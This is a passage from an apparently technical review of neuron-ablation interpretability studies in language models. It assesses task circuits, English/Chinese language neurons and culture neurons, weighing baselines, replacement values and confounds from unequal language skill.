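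Most neuron circuits have a milder form of this problem. A task's circuit contains a median of only about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example. For heads and blocks, the median is 89% with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP. The neurons in an addition circuit are therefore the small stable part of a set that mostly changes from one sum to the next.

The specificity gap does not correct for lesion size, and neuron circuits vary widely in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit has 173 neurons for the hard science questions and 6,874 for the colour task. The colour circuit is more than five times as large as the average of the other tasks' circuits, which could explain much of the gap on that task. The hard science questions provide a much stronger test, because the other tasks' circuits are on average 15 times as large as theirs. Ablating the 173 neurons still removed more than half of the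 model's accuracy on these questions, while ablating another task's circuit removed less than a third on average. That average includes the circuit for the easy science questions, which overlaps with the circuit for the hard ones, so the gap probably understates how specific the 173 neurons are.

### Replacement value, circuit size and reuse

Mean ablation widened the neuron gaps under both attribution methods, probably because Li and Subramani took the mean over corrupted examples of the task being tested. Unlike zero, that mean preserves any constant activation a neuron has on the task, so ablating another task's neurons should do less damage. Zero ablation is then the stricter test, and its gaps are still large.

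Li and Subramani also varied the share of units in the circuits. When they raised it from 10% to 30%, the neuron gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. Heads and blocks showed almost no gap for most circuit sizes.

Li and Subramani suggest that the lack of specificity may not be purely a fault of the method, because a model may learn general operations, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the prompt, and use them for many tasks. This could help it to generalise. One of the three attention heads common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B fits this description, because it attends to digits in sums and to names in the names task. Another directs about three-quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which looks less like an operation for solving tasks. Earlier studies took heads common to two tasks as evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani point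 out that units needed for *every* task would also be common to those two, so the comparison has to include unrelated tasks.

Li and Subramani varied two of the four controls, the replacement value and the severity, and the contrast between neurons and larger units held in both cases. Their random baseline matched neurons by count but could not match EAP-IG's heads and blocks by type, and they do not state how many random sets they drew. They did not match task difficulty, and intact accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, but the specificity gap holds the task fixed.

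### English and Chinese neurons in 17 models

Comparing two languages seems better matched than comparing sums with science questions, because researchers can give the model the same sentences in translation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* used 44 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, 32 for selecting neurons and 12 for testing. It ranked neurons by the size of their activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, then set the top fraction to zero. The models came from five families and had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

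Chinese selectivity is the rise in loss on Chinese minus the rise on English after ablating the Chinese neurons. English selectivity is the rise on English minus the rise on Chinese after ablating the English neurons. The interaction is the sum of the two selectivities. These are six of the 17 models, and losses are in nats.

| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
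| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.5 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

Chinese selectivity and the interaction were significantly positive in all 17 models, but English selectivity was indistinguishable from zero in 12, so only five models showed a full double dissociation. Some of the 12 null results may be imprecise because each language had only 12 test sentences.

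The asymmetry also depended on how the neurons were ranked. In nine models, the audit ranked them again by the difference in activation between the languages, ignoring the gradient. Chinese and English selectivity were then each significant in seven of the nine.

### Could unequal skill explain the asymmetry?

Most of these models probably learned from far more English than Chinese. If their Chinese is more fragile as a result, any lesion will tend to do more damage to it. Let F be this extra damage to Chinese, and let S_C and S_E be the true selectivities of the two sets of neurons. If the effects simply add up,

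Chinese selectivity = S_C + F

English selectivity = S_E − F

Fragility therefore raises one score and lowers the other, matching the pattern the audit found. Fragility cancels out of the interaction, which would explain why the interaction is positive everywhere. If the two sets are equally selective, F is half the difference between the scores, or 5.3 nats for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for Qwen3-14B. F lies between −0.5 and 1.5 in the seven Qwen models and between 2.2 and 6.5 in the other ten. The Qwen models, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, presumably saw more Chinese in training, so unequal skill predicts this split between families.

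Another possible explanation for the split is that a model trained mostly on English may use nearly all of its neurons for English and keep a small, concentrated set for Chinese. S_C would then be larger than S_E even if the two languages were equally fragile. Two scores cannot determine three unknowns, but researchers could get a third measurement by enlarging random lesions until they do substantial damage and comparing the rise in loss on the two languages.

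Unequal skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry changed when the audit ranked the neurons differently in the same models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports the opposite asymmetry in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the model's English neurons raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats, while ablating its Chinese neurons barely changed the loss on Chinese. That study compared seven languages, including Japanese, and classed few neurons as Chinese alone. The audit compared Chinese only with English, so it would have counted neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese as Chinese, along with any neuron that responds to everything except English.

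The audit compared its lesions with random ablations of the same size. The Chinese effect was stable as lesion size varied from 0.05% to 1% of neurons. The audit used only zero as a replacement value and suggests mean ablation as a useful next step. It did not control for differences in skill between languages. Its only safeguard against that confound was requiring both selectivities to be positive, and 12 models failed that requirement.

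The seven-language study also measured accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating a language's neurons lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 9.4 points in that language and 0.2 points in the others. A random control matched for displacement did almost no damage. Selectivity fell as the sets of ablated neurons grew, but it stayed above that of two other selection methods. For the neurons selected by its own method, the study tested only replacing activations with means, and it did not match the languages for difficulty. Even so, the cross-language comparisons make a general difference in fragility a poor explanation for most of the results.

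### When the weaker languages are near chance

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, selected neurons in LLaMA2-7B by their contribution to the model's answers, which they estimated with a backward pass. They tested the model in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, using a separate four-option exam for each language. The intact model scored 45.8%, 34.7% and 37.2%, respectively. The deficits are in percentage points.

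| Neurons set to zero | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Random, same number | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Selected for Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Random, same number | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, same number | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Only the Vietnamese results clearly support Le and Li's conclusion that ablating each set of language-specific neurons mainly harms its own language. Ablating the Chinese set harmed Chinese less than ablating random neurons did. Ablating the English set harmed English only 0.3 points more than ablating the Vietnamese set did, so the evidence for English-specific neurons is weak.

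The model's unequal skill across languages changes the English result further. Guessing would score 25%, so the model scored 20.8 points above chance in English, 9.7 in Chinese and 12.2 in Vietnamese. Ablating the English neurons removed 53% of this margin in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese, so by this measure they mattered least for English.

Le and Li also tested neurons chosen by how often they are active in each language. In all three cases, ablating these neurons damaged the matching language less than ablating random neurons did. This selection rule favours neurons that are inactive on most text, so zeroing them is a very small lesion.

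Their random baseline supports the English and Vietnamese sets but counts against the Chinese one. They used zero as the only replacement value, tested one set size per language, and did not match the exams for difficulty.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, left English out of their ablations because a model's main language often behaves differently from the rest. For each of nine other languages, they removed the two most language-specific feature directions from one layer at a time, and the loss rose mainly in that language. In some layers, removing two French features together harmed French more than the sum of their separate effects, while the damage to Spanish and Japanese was roughly additive. Removing only one feature would therefore have understated how selectively the pair affects French. The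 researchers compared lesions of one and two features, but their main results include no random directions, no second replacement value and no matching for skill.

Fragility may not have the same sign in every language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) zeroed neurons it selected on ordinary text but not on shuffled text, and the models' predictions improved in English and French. A single constant such as F can only approximate such differences.

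### Culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language. They treated each of six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) as the language of one culture. They found language neurons using Wikipedia and culture neurons using a collection of proverbs, survey answers, social norms, literature and other texts. In both cases they selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in a few languages or cultures. They called a culture's neurons *pure* if they were not also neurons for that culture's language. Pure culture neurons made up 56.7% of culture neurons on average over four models.

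Setting a culture's neurons to zero raised perplexity mainly on texts from that culture. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing only the pure culture neurons produced about 76% of the effect, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models encode culture separately from language to a considerable degree.

The experiment is weak evidence for that separation because every culture in it has its own language. A neuron that just missed the 1% cut-off for the Persian language would count as a pure culture neuron if it met the cut-off on the Persian cultural texts. Testing the pure culture neurons on ordinary Persian text, such as Wikipedia, would show whether they are specific to the culture or the language. Comparing two cultures that share a language would be a better test.

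The selection rule also partly explains why the effects on other cultures are small. It favors neurons that are seldom active on those cultures' texts, so zeroing them there changes little. Comparing perplexity increases across languages adds another bias, because the same increase in loss raises perplexity more in a language the model predicts less well. If a lesion raises the loss by 0.1 nats in two languages, a perplexity of 20 rises by 2.1 and a perplexity of 8 by only 0.8.

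Each random lesion used the average number of neurons per culture, not the number in the set it was compared with. Persian and Danish had more selected neurons than English, so their lesions were larger than the random ones. This mismatch is too small to explain why the culture lesions had a large effect and the random ones a negligible effect. The baseline therefore supports the claim that culture neurons matter more than arbitrary neurons. Namazifard and Galke did not match the languages for skill, vary the severity of the lesions or try a replacement value other than zero.

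*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stronger baseline, averaged over ten random draws. Namazifard and Galke found no neuron common to all six cultures, but this study found "culture-general" neurons whose ablation lowered scores on several cultural benchmarks and did less harm to general language tests. Accuracy on one control task stayed at almost 100% after the ablation, which the study cites as evidence that the neurons are not superficial, but a ceiling effect could also explain that result.

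*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of selecting neurons for 25 cultural groups. Ablating random neurons again did little damage, and the selection methods disrupted cultural knowledge in different ways. The ablated models still answered in the required multiple-choice format, so formatting failures do not explain their lower scores.
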